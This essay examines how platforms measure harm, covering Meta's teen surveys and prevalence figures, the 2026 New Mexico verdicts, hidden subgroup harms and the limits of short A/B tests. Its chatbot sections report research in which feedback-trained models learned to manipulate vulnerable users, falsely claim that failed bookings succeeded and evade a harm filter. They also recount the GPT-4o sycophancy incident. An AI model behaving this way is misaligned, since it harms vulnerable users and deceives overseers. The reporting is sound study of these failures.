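According to Bejar's email and testimony, 51% of Instagram users surveyed said they had had a bad experience in the past week. About 1% of those users reported the content, and Instagram took it down for about 2% of those who reported it. At these rates, out of a million users, about 510,000 would have a bad experience in a week, 5,100 would report the content, and 100 would get it taken down.

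| Step | Share of the previous step | Users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | | 1,000,000 |
| Had a bad experience in the past week | 51% | 510,000 |
| Reported the content | 1% | 5,100 |
| Saw Instagram remove it | 2% | 102 |

Counting removals would capture about one in 5,000 of the people affected. Counting reports would capture more, but still miss 99% of them. Most of what upset people may have been within the rules, so the low removal rate doesn't prove that reviewers made mistakes. If so, the number would still be close to 100 even if reviewers applied the rules perfectly.

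This is a serious problem for the video app's count of reports per thousand views, which depends on both how many viewers are upset and how many of them report it. The design of the form strongly affects how many report. When Bejar's earlier team first gave 13- and 14-year-olds a tool for dealing with bullying and harassment, 11% of those who opened it completed the questions. The team rewrote the tool with teenagers' help, and completion rose to 82%, even though the new version had more steps. If Facebook had used completed forms as its harm metric, the same amount of bullying would have looked seven times worse after the rewrite.

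The email also gave figures for what users aged 13 to 15 had experienced in the past week: 21.8% said someone had bullied them, 39.4% had felt worse after comparing themselves with others, and 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances. These figures were too high because the survey asked for people's ages only after they had reported a bad experience, so the percentages left out everyone who reported none. Company researchers had given Bejar the uncorrected figures, and later revised the one for unwanted sexual advances to 13%.

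The correction implies that about 53% of this age group had some kind of bad experience, close to the 51% for all users. Applying it to the other two figures would lower them to roughly 12% for bullying and 21% for comparison. The mistake nearly doubled the most alarming number in an email to the chief executive, which shows that denominator problems can distort survey results as much as they distort prevalence.

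### How far to trust the survey

Meta's survey found that 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted nude images and 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (Rozen, 2026) describes a deposition in which Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesperson stressed that the 19% came from asking users, not from reviewing posts.

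Self-reports can be inaccurate, partly because people who had a bad week may be keener to answer. If 34% of users had a bad experience and were twice as likely as the others to respond, 51% of responses would report one. Weighting the answers by age or country would not remove this error. People also misremember dates, so they can report an incident from last month as happening in "the past seven days".

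Meta's researchers knew about the problem with dates. An older survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), let people answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", so they could report older incidents without placing them in the past week. Bejar notes that its results were in the same range as BEEF's. This is somewhat reassuring, though both surveys could be biased towards people with something to complain about.

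The spokesperson's objection is weaker, because a review of public posts would have missed most of the explicit images. Mosseri said in the same deposition that most of them arrived in private messages, which Meta is reluctant to read for privacy reasons. Meta could have learned about those images only by asking people.

Some bad experiences are also not harms the platform should prevent. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*, a post about an independent survey of US adults, reports that users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network, had many negative experiences from learning about crimes near their homes. A follow-up study found that they valued the conversations about these crimes. A company that tried to minimise bad experiences might hide the crime reports and leave people less safe.

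People's answers in BEEF about what they did next suggest that many of the experiences mattered to them. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, about 52% of users who had been bullied said it discouraged them from posting, and about 42% of those who saw self-harm content closed the app. These figures are also self-reported and come from a campaign group's summary, but the gap between the two measures is too wide for survey error alone to explain. Even if the true share of young teenagers receiving unwanted advances was half the corrected figure, it would still be about one in 15 every week.

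Bejar complains that executives responded to reports of harm by quoting prevalence. He testified that for Meta, "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist." He wants regulators to make companies publish the share of teenagers who receive unwanted advances, alongside their financial results. Surveys recorded these experiences, but Meta's public reports and much of its goal-setting relied on prevalence, which left most of them out.

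### What the verdicts decided

The dispute reached two juries in March 2026, but neither had to decide which measure was right. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Jurors agreed that the company had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience (Lee, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). One allegation on the jury's checklist was that Meta had failed to disclose how common content about teenage suicide was.

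The jury set a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. The judge had told jurors to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. A teenager could count as misled without having had a bad experience, so the 75,000 is not a measure of harm. The verdict supports the claim that Meta misdescribed its risks, but it doesn't validate the 51% or refute the 0.35%.

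The Los Angeles trial concerned whether Meta and YouTube should be liable for harms to children on their platforms. A verdict on liability also could not settle the argument about how often such harms occur.

In August, after a second phase of the trial without a jury, the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico found that Meta's prevalence reports were insufficient to disclose the risks to young users or to correct the company's misleading statements. One reason was that the reports were several menus deep in the app, and nobody saw a link to them when signing up. The judge also relied on an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems", and that teenagers could not learn from them how often experiences such as sexual exploitation occurred.

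Lubin's criticism needs qualifying, because prevalence doesn't depend on what the company's automatic filters catch if reviewers check a random sample of views. It still depends on what the rules cover and what reviewers can see, which is enough to support the judge's conclusion. The judge did not find that Meta had calculated prevalence wrongly, but an accurate figure can be a poor warning if it measures something other than what users want to know.

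Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the ruling added $567 million to the earlier penalty and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. It did not change the recommendation algorithms, partly because Meta's competitors use similar features. Meta said it would appeal. A related case by 29 states is also undecided. In June, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the states' deception claims proceed but declined to rule on any specific statement because neither side had identified the full list of statements (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

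### How a large harm to 2% of users disappears

Rewriting the definition doesn't help if the company then reports only an average. Suppose the video company surveys its viewers on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 100 and tests a new feed. For 98% of viewers, the new feed is slightly better and their scores rise by 1 point. The other 2% are recovering from eating disorders, and the feed shows them diet videos. Their scores fall by 30 points. The average change is

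$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 30 = +0.38$$

If 2% of viewers are harmed and the other 98% each gain 1 point, the dashboard shows a higher average as long as each harmed viewer loses less than 49 points. The median would also miss the harm, because it would show a gain of 1 point however much the 2% lost.

A larger test doesn't solve this problem, because the average really has risen. A larger test would help with a metric that counts only harm, but the company would need many viewers. Suppose 5% of all viewers have a serious bad experience in a month, and the new feed raises this to 15% among the vulnerable 2%. The overall rate goes from 5% to 5.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the company needs about 190,000 viewers in each test group. If it can identify the vulnerable viewers and compare them directly, it needs only about 140 in each group, which it would find among 7,000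 viewers per group.

Checking many groups leads to false alarms. If the company tests 50 groups at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two or three apparent effects by chance. Using a stricter threshold for each group fixes this and raises the number of vulnerable viewers needed from 140 to only about 300. It is harder to know which 50 groups to check.

A small group contributes little to an average. According to evidence in the New Mexico case, the top 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users by time spent were on it for at least 290 minutes a day. If each spent exactly 290 minutes, they would add 2.9 minutes to the average for all the state's teenage users, and halving their use would lower that average by 1.45 minutes. Internal emails reported by MLex put the number of victims of "inappropriate interactions with children" on Instagram at 500,000 a day in 2020,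 which would be 0.05% of a billion users.

The independent survey of US adults has the same limitation. The share reporting a negative experience on any platform fell from about a third to just over a quarter in a year. It fell significantly for Nextdoor, Reddit, TikTok and Facebook, and rose slightly, within the margin of error, for Instagram and LinkedIn. According to the survey's own analysis, some groups, such as teenage girls, could be doing worse while the average improves.

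### Chatbots that single out vulnerable users

Splitting results by group reveals harm when the people harmed give lower scores. But some people give higher scores to answers that harm them, and a system trained on ratings can learn to identify those people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

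The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

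In the four types of conversation, users sought support with problems such as gambling or violence, asked whether to try something risky, asked about politics, or asked the chatbot to book a trip or a table. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged gambling, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

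Williams and colleagues then made the support conversations more realistic by dividing the users into two types. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, while the others preferred sound advice. A short profile gave the chatbot a hint of the user's type, for instance by describing someone as easily convinced by the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

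The average rating rises in this case, and so do the ratings from the people the chatbot harms. A reviewer who reads conversations at random may also miss the harm. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal problems and 2% of those involve a gameable user, one conversation in 5,000 is affected, and a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing none of them.

The hint didn't have to mention vulnerability. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use the colour to tell them apart. A company that compared results by age, sex and country would have missed this. In another variant, the opening message contained no hint, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the rest.

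As Williams and colleagues point out, that 20% would probably depend on how common gameable users are. If a harmful answer gains as much rating from a gameable user as it loses from any other user, it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When the two kinds of user are equally common, any clue that a user is gameable is enough. When only 2% are gameable, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. Chatbots may often lack such strong evidence about a stranger, but one that remembers months of conversations with a user could have it.

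### Why the added safety checks had mixed results

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests but barely reduced its harmful behaviour in the support conversations, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

The other remedy was to have a second language model read each conversation and filter out the harmful ones before training. The researchers tested four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

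In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In the support conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

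Existing tests for flattery and toxic language were little help in finding the problem, because scores often changed little even in models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users in the support conversations were gameable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. Averaging again hides the harm, since a general test contains few prompts that resemble a vulnerable person asking for permission to gamble.

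A language model that judged conversations like those in training could recognise the obvious harm, but it often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless the profile said that the user was gullible. Harm can therefore be hard to define without knowing who the user is, because the same cheerful answer may be fine for one user and dangerous for another.

These experiments show that targeting can emerge, but not how common it is. The researchers chose what gameable users would reward, and they acknowledge that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. Real people who receive bad advice may also notice its effects and stop using the chatbot.

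### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI discovered a related problem with real users after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

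The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points less than a candid one, so training favours the candid answer. Three changes each add 0.12 points to the flattering answer's score. With one change, it is still 0.18 points behind, and with two it is 0.06 behind. With all three it is 0.06 ahead, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, because the candid answer would still score higher in every test.

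Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that the pre-release process involved hundreds of signals. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related issues.

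Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The choice was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects points out that odd behaviour is common in new models and that testers can struggle to say what is wrong. A company that stopped every release over a vague feeling would release very little. But the favourable A/B test was weak evidence against the worry that the model had become too eager to please, because users would be expected to like such a model.

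By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first public explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

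The fuller account, published on 2 May, gives no figures for the ratings or for how many people received harmful answers, so we cannot tell how much the averaging of ratings contributed. The missing definition clearly contributed, since no release test covered the behaviour. OpenAI also said it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where an agreeable answer can do the most damage.

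OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. These changes are sensible, but the account appeared too soon to include their results.

Research on other models suggests that sycophancy tests need careful design. Williams and colleagues used tests that gave reassuring scores to chatbots that encouraged theft and gambling. Standard knowledge tests mostly missed the extra mistakes that Ibrahim and colleagues' warm chatbots made with sad or mistaken users. A sycophancy test is most likely to help if it includes people in distress, people asking for permission to do something harmful, and conversations long enough for the model to learn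 who it is talking to.

### Which metrics detect which harms

Detecting harm also does not show that the system caused it. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) classify metrics by the questions they can be used to answer. Associational metrics, such as average ratings, describe what happens under the current system. Interventional metrics measure what happens when someone changes part of the system. Counterfactual metrics estimate what would have happened to a particular user if the past had been different.

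Prevalence and BEEF are both associational. A teenager who reports bullying on Instagram might have met the same bullies at school, and the survey can't measure how much Instagram added to the bullying. If Meta randomly assigned users to one of two versions of the app and compared their BEEF answers, the same questions would become an interventional metric.

Sharma and colleagues also measure users' lack of control over their own feeds, a harm that ratings and reports may miss. Suppose a viewer is tired of angry rants and wants to see cooking clips. Their "reachability" metric estimates how much she could raise her chance of seeing one by changing her ratings. If even her best efforts would raise it only from 5% to 6%, she has little control over her feed. A companion metric, "stability", measures how far other people's behaviour can change what she sees. In their experiments, an older type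 of recommender gave users more control than a neural network did, but also left them more exposed to other users' behaviour.

The table applies these distinctions and the cases above to common harms. "Survey" means a survey of bad experiences that reports results by group, and "monitor" means a model that reads posts or conversations.

| Harm | Prevalence | User reports | Average rating | Survey | Monitor |
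|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people see a post that breaks a rule | Yes | Partly, since few people report | Rarely | Yes, if it upset them | Usually |
| A cruel comment breaks no rule | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Only with context |
| An adult sends a teenager unwanted advances in private | Rarely | Rarely | No | Yes | Only with access to messages |
| A teenager loses sleep watching permitted videos | No | No | No, and it may rise | Only if it asks about sleep | No |
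| A feed seriously harms a known 2% of users | Only if content breaks a rule, and then diluted | Diluted | No | Yes, with enough answers from that group | Sometimes |
| A chatbot encourages a habit and the user is grateful | Only if a rule covers it | No | No, and it rises | Unlikely | If the harm is obvious |
| A chatbot lies about something the user cannot check | Only if reviewers see the records | No | No, and it may rise | No | If it sees the records and recognises the lie |
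| A viewer cannot steer the feed away from a topic | No | Rarely | Rarely | Only if it asks about control | No |
| Harm appears months later | No | Rarely | No | Only if repeated later | Rarely |

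## Harms that appear after the measurement ends

Some harms take months to build up, but most tests of a new feed end within two weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned about this gap. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. The platforms care about effects over a quarter or a year, so they have to extrapolate.

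An early reading can be too high or too low for two reasons, which Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe in *Novelty and Primacy*. People may try a new feature and then lose interest (novelty), or use it more as they get used to it (primacy). Changes in how often people come back are especially slow. On social media, according to the workshop, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, 28% of it is visible on day 14. A change that will eventually reduce a platform's daily users by 1% would then show a loss of 0.28%, and would pass a guardrail with a margin of 0.5% even if the company measured perfectly.

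### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

A surrogate is a short-run measure used in place of a long-run outcome. The simplest kind is an early reading of the same metric, such as visits in the first two weeks instead of visits six months later. A surrogate index combines one or more short-run measures into a prediction of the long-run outcome. The surrogate paradox occurs when the short-run measure indicates the wrong sign for the long-run effect, so a harmful change looks beneficial or a beneficial one looks harmful.

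Suppose the video company adds a guardrail on visits, in the belief that people whom the feed harms or disappoints will come back less often. It then tests a feed with more sensational clips. These raise visits by 1% at once, but viewers gradually learn that most of the clips disappoint. After $t$ days, the total effect on visits, in per cent, is

$$1 - 3\left(1 - e^{-t/60}\right)$$

| Day | Immediate appeal | Disappointment so far | Total effect |
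|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +1% | −0.33% | +0.67% |
| 14 | +1% | −0.62% | +0.38% |
| 63 | +1% | −1.95% | −0.95% |
| 180 | +1% | −2.85% | −1.85% |

The feed raises visits by an average of 0.68% over a two-week test, so it passes the guardrail. The effect turns negative around day 24, and the company eventually loses 2% of visits.

A surrogate index might not help. If the company's records show that people who visit 1% more in a fortnight tend to visit 0.8% more six months later, the index predicts a lasting gain of about 0.5%. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, explain the two assumptions behind such a prediction. The first, surrogacy, is that once someone's short-run measurements $S$ are known, the version they received gives no further information about their long-run outcome $Y$:

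$$P(Y \mid S, \text{new feed}) = P(Y \mid S, \text{old feed})$$

The second assumption, comparability, is that $S$ and $Y$ have the same relationship in the old records as in the new test. A permanent change can easily break the first assumption, because it continues to affect people after the test. For example, two viewers on different feeds may each open the app ten times in the first two weeks. The index predicts the same future for both, but only one of them faces months of disappointing clips.

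The sign of the effect can also reverse when different groups leave at different rates. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) warns that an algorithm can win an A/B test by greatly improving retention in a low-retention group, while a seemingly minor loss among the most loyal users does more damage in the long run. In an invented example, an app gains 100 regular and 100 occasional viewers a month. It loses 2% of its regulars and 20% of its occasional viewers each month, so it settles at 5,000 regulars and 500 occasional viewers. A new feed raises the monthly loss of regulars to 2.4% and cuts that of occasional viewers to 15%. In the first month, 20 more regulars leave and 25 more occasional viewers stay, a net gain of five. In the long run, the app settles at about 4,170 regulars and 670 occasional viewers, 12% fewer viewers in total than before.

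### Protective changes that looked like losses

Several real tests reversed in the other direction. Changes that were good for users seemed at first to hurt the platform. Facebook's data scientists sent people only a few notifications, favouring those they expected users to rate highly in a survey. Usage fell, and most companies would probably have ended the experiment then. According to the team's account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they kept it running for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended up higher than it would have been with the usual notifications.

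YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

Facebook also ran the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that demote low-quality posts. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising, had the biggest effect. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, though Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the difference.

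In all three cases, an engagement guardrail checked after a few weeks would have counted against the protective version. Unlike the fixes that threatened MSI, the protective version also benefited the platform, but a short test could not show that benefit.

The best-documented experiment is Bing's, which Song, Shi and Fu (2013) describe in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days in early 2011, researchers gave some users an older, worse ranking algorithm. The test included 2.2 million users. With the older algorithm, someone who searched for "yahoo email" might see Yahoo's home page, a how-to article and an encyclopedia entry above anything resembling the login page.

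Search sessions per user rose for the first three days and then fell, and the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. People also had to search more often to complete the same task, making 3.66 different queries per session on the first day, compared with 3.57 in the control group. The rise in queries could easily mislead a company, since one of Bing's executive-level goals was its share of all search queries, as *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) points out.

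Other metrics showed the problem as soon as the ranking got worse. For example, a smaller share of queries led the user to click a result and stay on the page for more than 30 seconds, which the researchers counted as a success. Long-run behaviour was a less sensitive measure of harm. Over the whole experiment, people with the worse ranking used the search engine on 4.500 days on average, against 4.515 for the others, a difference of about 0.3%. The difference was so small partly because many queries still had the same top few results. Even so, a company that tracked only how often people returned would have needed a very large test to notice that it had damaged its main product.

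### Why quality produces reversals

Sigerson and colleagues' participants said reversals are more common in three areas: content quality, certain pricing experiments, and games that charge players heavily. Heavy charges can raise a game's revenue until the players leave.

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that ranking by engagement favours items that look better than they are, because people click before they can judge some kinds of quality. They can judge a joke or a picture immediately, so engagement is a reasonable guide to how good it is. They usually can't tell until later whether a striking headline is true or whether the article behind it is any good. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by appearance alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, tasteless apples. The platform gets the click at once, and the disappointment affects later visits.

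Dishonest publishers make this worse because they can choose from all possible headlines, not just the true ones. The most appealing headlines are therefore disproportionately false. Readers learn some scepticism, but they still click on some false headlines because an intriguing one might be true.

Platforms can correct for this by adding quality metrics to the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues define these as item scores that don't depend on who sees the item, such as scores for spam or toxicity. Their paper came from a workshop with 18 participants and seven large platforms. Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality metric significantly increase long-run retention. Most platforms give these metrics substantial weight, even though this reduces engagement at first.

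There is less public evidence for this belief than its popularity suggests. It consists mainly of the YouTube test and Facebook's group with fewer quality terms. The two workshop papers share several authors and cite the same cases, so they aren't independent evidence.

The relationship between quality and engagement is also hard to measure. If a platform penalises low-quality posts, only the most engaging of them reach anyone's feed. Among the posts people see, lower quality will then be correlated with higher engagement, even if the two are unrelated across all posts. Participants knew about this problem but thought they often had enough other evidence that the negative relationship was real.

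Asking users is another way to find posts that people value after the first glance. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" survey, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. But these predictions are weak. One platform said its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explain about 4% of the variation. This is a serious limitation for proposals like Milli and colleagues' simulated feeds, which used the actual answers.

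### Advertising load

The effect of showing more advertisements also grows slowly. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied "ads blindness", in which people who see too many poor ads learn to ignore all ads. Their paper, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), explains how they separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change.

In one design, both groups return to the same version when the test ends, so any difference that remains must come from what people learned during the test. The company has to wait months for a result. A second design gives the new version each day to a fresh random group of people who normally have the old one, and compares them with people who have had the new version throughout. Suppose on day 60 the fresh group clicks on 5% of ads and the long-exposed group on 4.7%. Both groups are seeing the new version,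 so the long-exposed group has learned to click 6% less.

A video company would have trouble copying the second design. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that it gives biased results when the system personalises what people see. After 60 days, the recommender has learned about the long-exposed viewers under the new version, so the two groups no longer see the same thing. The difference between them therefore reflects both the viewers' learning and the recommender's.

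The method worked well enough for Google to change its search ads business. The quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked predicted how their willingness to click would change, so the team could build a formula that estimated long-run effects from short-run measures. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and revenue. They worked in Google's search ads group, but Google had little reason to make that cut unless it believed their results.

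For 21 months, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many audio ads its listeners heard. More ads led to less listening, and the effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown, according to the review of earlier work in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024). The direction of the effect did not change, but a larger drop in listening can still reverse a decision about revenue. For example, if a service plays 10% more ads per hour and loses 4% of its listening in the first month, its advertising revenue rises by 5.6%. If the loss grows to 12%, revenue ends up 3.2% lower than at the start.

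### How often short tests are right

Most of Sigerson and colleagues' participants did not think these cases made two-week tests unreliable. They thought that reversals were rare, and that the published literature exaggerates how common they are because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. Bing's worse ranking is consistent with this, since the early rise in sessions was not significant.

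Changes in the size of an effect are more common than reversals. When Pinterest began showing badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Launching on the basis of the early figure would still have been right, but a forecast based on it would have predicted almost three times the lasting gain.

The most systematic comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms from 200 tests. They used data from the first 14 days to predict each member's average daily outcome over 63 days. The prediction would have led to the same launch decision as the full measurement about 95% of the time.

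High agreement between the two-week method and the two-month decision is easier to achieve when few versions deserve a launch. The two-week method would have launched 65% of the versions that had a significant gain at two months, and 79% of the versions it would have launched had such a gain. These figures fit together if about one version in ten had a significant gain. Among 1,000 versions, the two-week method would then launch 65 of the 100 with a significant gain, miss 35, and launch 17 others. It would agree with the two-month decision in about 950 cases, but launching nothing would agree in 900.

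More reassuringly, the two-week method would not have launched any version with a significant loss at two months. Zhang and colleagues also make a good business case for short tests. A company would need to run about 53% more tests at two weeks than at two months to find as many improvements, but the shorter tests could free enough capacity to run up to 300% more.

The comparison has limits as a test for slow harm, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. With the sensational clips, the average loss over the 63 days is only 0.14%, although the loss has reached 0.95% by day 63. Two months may also be too short, since YouTube's watch time had recovered only by three months and Facebook's notification experiment took a year.

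The figures are also for a rule that launches only significant improvements. If two-week readings miss lasting losses as often as they miss lasting gains, a guardrail that blocks only significant losses would let through about a third of the lasting losses.

Some reversals may also go unseen because teams usually stop an experiment early if it looks clearly bad, and so never learn whether its effect would have changed sign. Facebook's team kept its notification test running only because of a hunch. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. The best reading is that a two-week test usually gets the direction right for ordinary changes, but that a company should be much less confident in the result when a change affects the quality of what people see.

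### Harm to people who stay

Nearly all of this evidence concerns retention, time spent or revenue. If the short-run and long-run readings of such a metric agree, the company knows that people will keep coming back, but not whether they are better off.

Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Low-quality content attracts clicks and then drives people away, so a longer test tends to expose it. Sensitive content also often attracts engagement, but demoting it often hurts retention, so a longer test doesn't help. Users often say in surveys that they like it, too.

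People can use a product less without placing a measurably lower value on it. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people from this group and the rest of Facebook, offering them money to give up Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be real. People who saw ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. But the median price for giving it up was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

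The study could reliably detect only differences of about $3.18 or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss to users. It also surveyed only people who were still active, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. Several of the researchers worked for Meta. Still, judging the ads only by time spent would have suggested a much larger loss to users than the survey found.

A company could instead measure well-being directly, but broad measures of it change little in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically shift them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, a company would need answers from about 39,000 people in each group.

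Facebook had publicly justified MSI as good for well-being. In a 2018 survey of 100,000 people, users with MSI reported no better general well-being than a group that had gone without it for six months. Another test that year found a 0.5% increase in the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating, which is some evidence against users' complaints about their feeds at the time. Neither study measured how publishers and political parties responded.

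Narrower questions work better than questions about general well-being. An Instagram experiment found that hiding the number of likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% without affecting general well-being. In another experiment, users reported that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. One platform in the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to raise general well-being.

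### What long holdout groups cost

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more. Participants thought that even a few such tests were often worth the expense, since they are the only way to check whether a surrogate predicts the long-term outcome it stands in for.

Holdout groups can be expensive. Facebook had about 2.9 billion users in 2022, so its group without ads contained roughly 14.5 million people who brought in almost no advertising revenue. Engineers must also keep old versions working while the rest of the product changes. And if the new version is better, everyone in the holdout group goes without it. When the new version is a safety measure, this is an ethical problem as well as a commercial one. The people in Facebook's group with fewer quality terms presumably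 saw more clickbait than other users for two years so that the company could measure the terms' value.

A holdout group that receives none of the launches can't show which launch caused a loss. Testing one feature at a time avoids this problem but is slow. Google's ad studies usually took about three months each, so its researchers had very few data points to fit models to.

Hartog and colleagues propose a method that uses a company's past long experiments to predict the lasting effect of a new one. It treats each past experiment as one observation and bases its prediction on those whose early effects resemble the new experiment's. They tested it on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, predicting the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. The method avoids the surrogacy assumption, but few companies have run so many long experiments, and the new change has to resemble some of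 the old ones.

Even a well-tested surrogate can fail once teams start trying to raise it. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a platform where engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, the notification raises engagement on day 7, which may no longer predict engagement on day 60. The company would need another long experiment to find out.

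## Ways to keep an added metric informative

The weekly notification works because the team knows the company will look at engagement on day 7. If the company kept the day secret, or drew it at random afterwards, the team would gain much less from the trick. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a range of such precautions, mostly designed for people such as teachers and salespeople. Each has drawbacks. For instance, people may see a secret metric as unfair, and they can't learn from feedback they never receive. Some of the precautions also work on software, while others work only on the people around it.

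### Keeping the metric out of training and tuning

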